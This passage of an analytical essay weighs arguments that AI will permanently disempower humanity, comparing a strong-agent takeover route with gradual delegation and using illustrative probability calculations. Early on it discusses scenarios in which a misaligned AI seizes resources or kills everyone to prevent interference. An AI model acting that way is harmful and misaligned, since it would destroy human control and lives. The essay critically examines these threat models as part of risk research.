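The distributed route also gives less support to Dung's prediction of extinction, which he considers the most likely form of disempowerment. He argues that a misaligned system could use the resources people need to survive for its own goals, and that killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference. He also struggles to see why an advanced AI that didn't need human labour would keep people alive. These arguments depend on what a system has reason to do, and a program that plans delivery routes has no reason to take over farmland or kill the people who live there.

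*Gradual Disempowerment* offers different reasons to fear extinction. AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people couldn't afford necessities, or the economy might stop maintaining supply chains that people depend on. Both could happen without hostile AI, but only if people had lost nearly all their purchasing power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that some people would still own capital, and that governments could impose a tax of more than 50% on any income AI systems earned and give the money to humans.

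Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's counterargument that owning capital may not be enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. During the industrial revolution, English landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs despite their strong initial position. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so the example is much better evidence for a loss of influence than for extinction.

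Dung's date of 2100 needs new support too. He bases it on forecasts of computing power and on the expectation that a capable system would succeed fairly quickly once it tried. On the distributed route, disempowerment happens only once delegation has spread and recovery has become unrealistic. In the simple model of selection, an advantage of 10 percentage points a year takes heavy delegators from 5% of economic activity to 95% in about 59 years. If they reached 5% in 2030, they would reach 95% in about 2089, leaving about 11 years for the loss to become permanent. If they reached 5% in 2045, they would not reach 95% until about 2104, after Dung's date.

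With an advantage of 30 points, the same change would take only 20 years, and some defenders expect it to be fast. thezvi points out that "gradual" is relative to sudden takeover scenarios and may not mean very many years. Dung says his argument doesn't depend on the year 2100 and would be more plausible with a later date. But with a later date, he could no longer warn that most children born today will live to see humanity's disempowerment.

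### Changing the argument under pressure

A more general complaint is that if defenders of a claim produce a new argument whenever an old one fails, no objection can count against the claim. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), an essay that distinguishes six such arguments, warns that when a field keeps its conclusions but changes its reasons for them, its members may be reasoning towards something they already want to believe. The essay adds that the quality of arguments matters much more than their number, because weak ones are easy to make up.

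Arguments for AI risk have changed in this way before. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identifies three features of the argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from misaligned AI, its abilities jump suddenly, and catastrophe is likely. Christiano and Grace later dropped the sudden jump but kept the focus on misalignment, and others proposed dangers unrelated to misalignment. The distributed route requires neither a sudden jump nor misalignment, so it keeps only the third feature, that catastrophe is likely.

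However, the dates count against the charge of evasion. *Gradual Disempowerment* recounts that in 2002 Bostrom described how evolutionary development might erode humanity's potential or core values, perhaps over a long time. Christiano published his scenario in 2019 and Critch published his in 2021, before Grace's objection in 2022 and Dung's argument in 2024. So nobody invented the distributed route to rescue Dung's argument, although people can still use it that way.

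Having several arguments isn't suspicious in itself, either. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* credits the researcher Beth Barnes with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Before anyone had built these weapons, people could have worried that someone would use them deliberately or set them off by accident, that they would destabilise politics, or that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected. The last worry turned out to be mistaken, but fearing nuclear weapons was still reasonable.

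A better test is whether people become less confident when one of their arguments fails. The size of the drop should depend on how much of their confidence came from that argument.

### Reasons to think the conclusion gains support

On the broad reading, the cause of disempowerment doesn't matter, so if the distributed route works, it leads to what Dung predicts. He also left room for other routes by treating his premises as setting only a lower bound on the probability of his conclusion. He mentions the deliberate release of hostile AI and, as a separate argument, a person or group using capable AI to seize control of humanity. An objection to his fourth premise reduces the lower bound but doesn't set an upper one.

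Some invented numbers show what a second route adds. Let *A* be the probability of the strong-agent route, and let *B* be the probability of the distributed route if the strong-agent route doesn't happen. Then

P(permanent disempowerment by either route) = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *B*

The factor (1 − *A*) is there because humanity can't gradually lose power that a strong agent has already taken.

Suppose someone starts with *A* = 0.20 and *B* = 0.10, for a total of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28. They then find the equivocation objection persuasive and reduce *A* to 0.05. The total becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145.

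| | Strong-agent route only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|
| If the objection fails | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| If the objection succeeds | 0.05 | 0.145 |

Whether this strengthens the conclusion depends on the comparison. The total of 0.145 is nearly three times the 0.05 that would remain after the objection without the distributed route. But it is only about half of 0.28, and it is less than 0.20, the starting figure of someone who had never thought about the distributed route. With these numbers, the reply recovers only part of what the objection removed.

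The same numbers can help show whether the person is evading the objection. Suppose they accept it but keep their total at 0.28. They would have to raise *B* from 0.10 to about 0.24, and would need new evidence for doing so, such as evidence that people delegate faster than they had thought or that lost skills are harder to rebuild. Without such evidence, they are protecting their original conclusion.

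thezvi describes a similar structure in terms of two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and if they fail, they lose. Gradual disempowerment is a problem for the second phase, which humanity reaches only by succeeding in the first. So *B* describes how dangerous the world would still be after people had avoided the more familiar disasters.

Critch has published probability estimates for two such routes. He gives about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems and goes extinct as a result. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes him as giving "an additional 50%" to humanity gradually ceding control to AGI and dying out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict, which leaves about 15% for all other outcomes.

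Because the 50 points come out of the remaining 65, *B* is 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. Critch is therefore claiming that if humanity survived the first danger, it would have only about a one in four chance of surviving the second. Adding the two figures, as he does, makes this claim look much weaker than it is. He assigns 40 of the 50 points to 2030 to 2040, and expects the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. Extinction on that schedule would come well before Dung's deadline, but the estimates are not an argument that it will happen.

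### What the two routes have in common

The formula holds whether or not the two routes are independent, as long as *B* is the probability of the distributed route *given* that the strong-agent route hasn't happened. This can differ from the distributed route's overall probability if both routes depend on the same thing.

For example, suppose there is a 0.50 probability that AI progress stalls early and neither route is possible. If progress continues, each route has a probability of 0.40, independently of the other. The overall probability of each is then 0.20, and ignoring their shared dependence on progress would give a total of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36. The correct total is 0.50 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.32. If no strong agent takes power, that is some evidence that progress has stalled, so *B* should be 0.15 rather than 0.20.

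Other shared causes work the same way. Weak regulation and intense rivalry between companies could lead to both reckless development and hasty delegation. Cappelen and colleagues raise a related problem about safeguards against AI, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese. Several safeguards protect people much better if the weaknesses of one are unrelated to the weaknesses of the next.

If the equivocation objection is right, the reason it is right could also affect *B*. AI systems might remain weakly agentic because customers dislike giving software broad goals, and those customers would probably also be slow to hand over important decisions. If *B* fell to 0.04, the total would be only 0.088. Alternatively, developers might have succeeded in making AI obedient and pleasant to work with, so managers delegate more to it. If *B* rose to 0.15, the total would be about 0.19. The figure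 of 0.145 assumes that whatever keeps AI systems from being strong agents has no effect on delegation.

A strong agent might also try to take power and fail. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban on research on more powerful AI. After a failed takeover, frightened voters might support such a ban and demand that people take back some of the decisions they had delegated to AI. *B* would then be lower than if AI had never alarmed anyone.

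Beliefs about the future can also be a shared cause. Jedlička discusses the self-fulfilling prophecy, as when customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing, withdraw their money, and make it fail. If enough executives believed that AI would soon run every company, they might stop training managers and race to build more powerful systems. This would make both routes more likely, even if the original belief had little basis.

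### Why another route may add very little

Adding a second route can't lower the total probability of disempowerment as long as the estimate for the first stays the same, but that is true of any route. For example, a mining company run by AI might accidentally steer an asteroid into the Earth, but including this possibility barely raises the total.

So the 0.10 for the distributed route needs its own support. The route depends on four claims, and one way to reach 0.10 is to give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, each assuming the earlier ones are true. If the last claim, that nobody will be able to undo the result, had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, *B* would be about 0.01 and the total just under 0.06. Someone could be confident that AI systems will interact badly, that people will delegate and that competition will speed this up, and still think the distributed route adds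 only about one percentage point.

Detailed scenarios can make a route seem more likely than it is. Jedlička thinks a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also leaves out resistance. In it, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly converge until society collapses. He also discusses a model of AI improving itself without human help, which explicitly assumes that nothing except limited resources will disrupt the AI's progress.

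But a longer list of harms doesn't always make a scenario less likely. Each added harm lowers the probability of societal collapse if all five of Kasirzadeh's harms must become severe first, but raises it if any two would be enough.

Expert opinion doesn't settle how likely the routes are. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Of the 135 researchers contacted, 75 answered this question, and the five scenarios came out roughly equally likely. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't show how probable any scenario is overall. An equal share for each of the six options would be about 0.17% if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and about 8% if it is 50%. We would also expect roughly equal shares if nobody knew which scenario was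 the most likely.

There is also a risk of double counting. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in control, so it treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to look at those two risks rather than an important separate risk. If this is right, competition and delegation might explain why *A* is as high as it is, or why most people lose power to a small group, but add little to the probability that all humans lose it. The paper still regards one version as distinct and possibly plausible, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power.

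### What each route would require people to do

A conclusion is easier to defend when many routes could lead to it, but it also gives less practical guidance. A comment on *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance* accepts that the most general argument for working on AI is the most likely to be correct, but objects that such arguments tell people very little about how to solve the problem. For example, someone who knows only that humanity may lose its power doesn't know whether to inspect AI systems or reform parliaments.

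The strong-agent route requires a capable system that tries to take power, so alignment would prevent it. If alignment fails, people can still try to detect hostile systems and disable them. On the distributed route, every system might do what its users ask while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore says that methods of aligning individual systems are not enough.

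Cappelen and colleagues consider four ways humanity could survive: the science is too hard for AI to become extremely powerful, people ban extremely powerful AI, its goals are harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. They calculate that if each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The calculation doesn't specify how AI would destroy humanity.

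With these figures, AI becomes extremely powerful in 25% of cases. In 18.75% of all cases, it does so but harmless goals or human oversight protect humanity from a hostile system. Neither safeguard would necessarily stop people from delegating too much to AI. If humanity gradually lost its power in a tenth of the cases where these safeguards worked, the total risk of disempowerment would rise from 6.25% to about 8.1%.

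Remedies for the distributed route would have to change how people use AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight for critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. They expect restrictions mainly to buy time, because companies gain more by evading a rule when following it means giving up more value. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan, and they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", the study of how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human values.

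Chin similarly expects that much of the work would have to happen after AI is developed, by managing how society adopts it and making sure that people can meet their needs. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. For example, citizens could keep control of their pensions without understanding the software that calculates them, as long as they can notice wrong payments and force someone to correct them.

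Keeping people in charge has drawbacks too. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If an AI system were much better than diplomats at preventing wars, a law that reserved peace talks for humans could lead to many deaths. Such a law would be easier to justify if the distributed route to disempowerment were likely.

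Measures against one route can also make the other worse. Cappelen and colleagues suggest treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, so that systems with their own goals are more willing to live peacefully with humans. This might make a violent takeover less likely. But if those rights included owning property, AI systems could accumulate the wealth that Kulveit and colleagues want humans to keep.

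The equivocation objection affects which route deserves more attention. Before the objection, with *A* at 0.20 and *B* at 0.10, halving *A* would reduce the total from 0.28 to 0.19, while halving *B* would reduce it only to 0.24. After the objection, with *A* at 0.05, halving *A* would reduce the total from 0.145 to about 0.12, and halving *B* to about 0.10. With these invented numbers, a critic who convinces people that takeover is unlikely gives them a reason to work on delegation instead. The comparison assumes that halving either probability would be equally difficult, which may be far from true.

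Better alignment could increase the total. Suppose it halves *A* from 0.05 to 0.025, but people trust the safer systems with more decisions, so *B* rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The total would be about 0.152, slightly more than before. Alignment could also lower *B*, because a truthful assistant can warn people that they are losing control. Alignment research is therefore worth doing for either route, but its benefit on the distributed route depends on how people use the systems it makes trustworthy.

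The routes may also call for different timing. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* considers work on AI takeover urgent but suggests leaving most work on gradual losses until they emerge, when they would be easier to study. Waiting makes sense if recovery will be about as easy later as it is now. In the benefits office, recovery would be harder later, because training new caseworkers costs the city much less while it still employs a few people who remember how to decide a claim.
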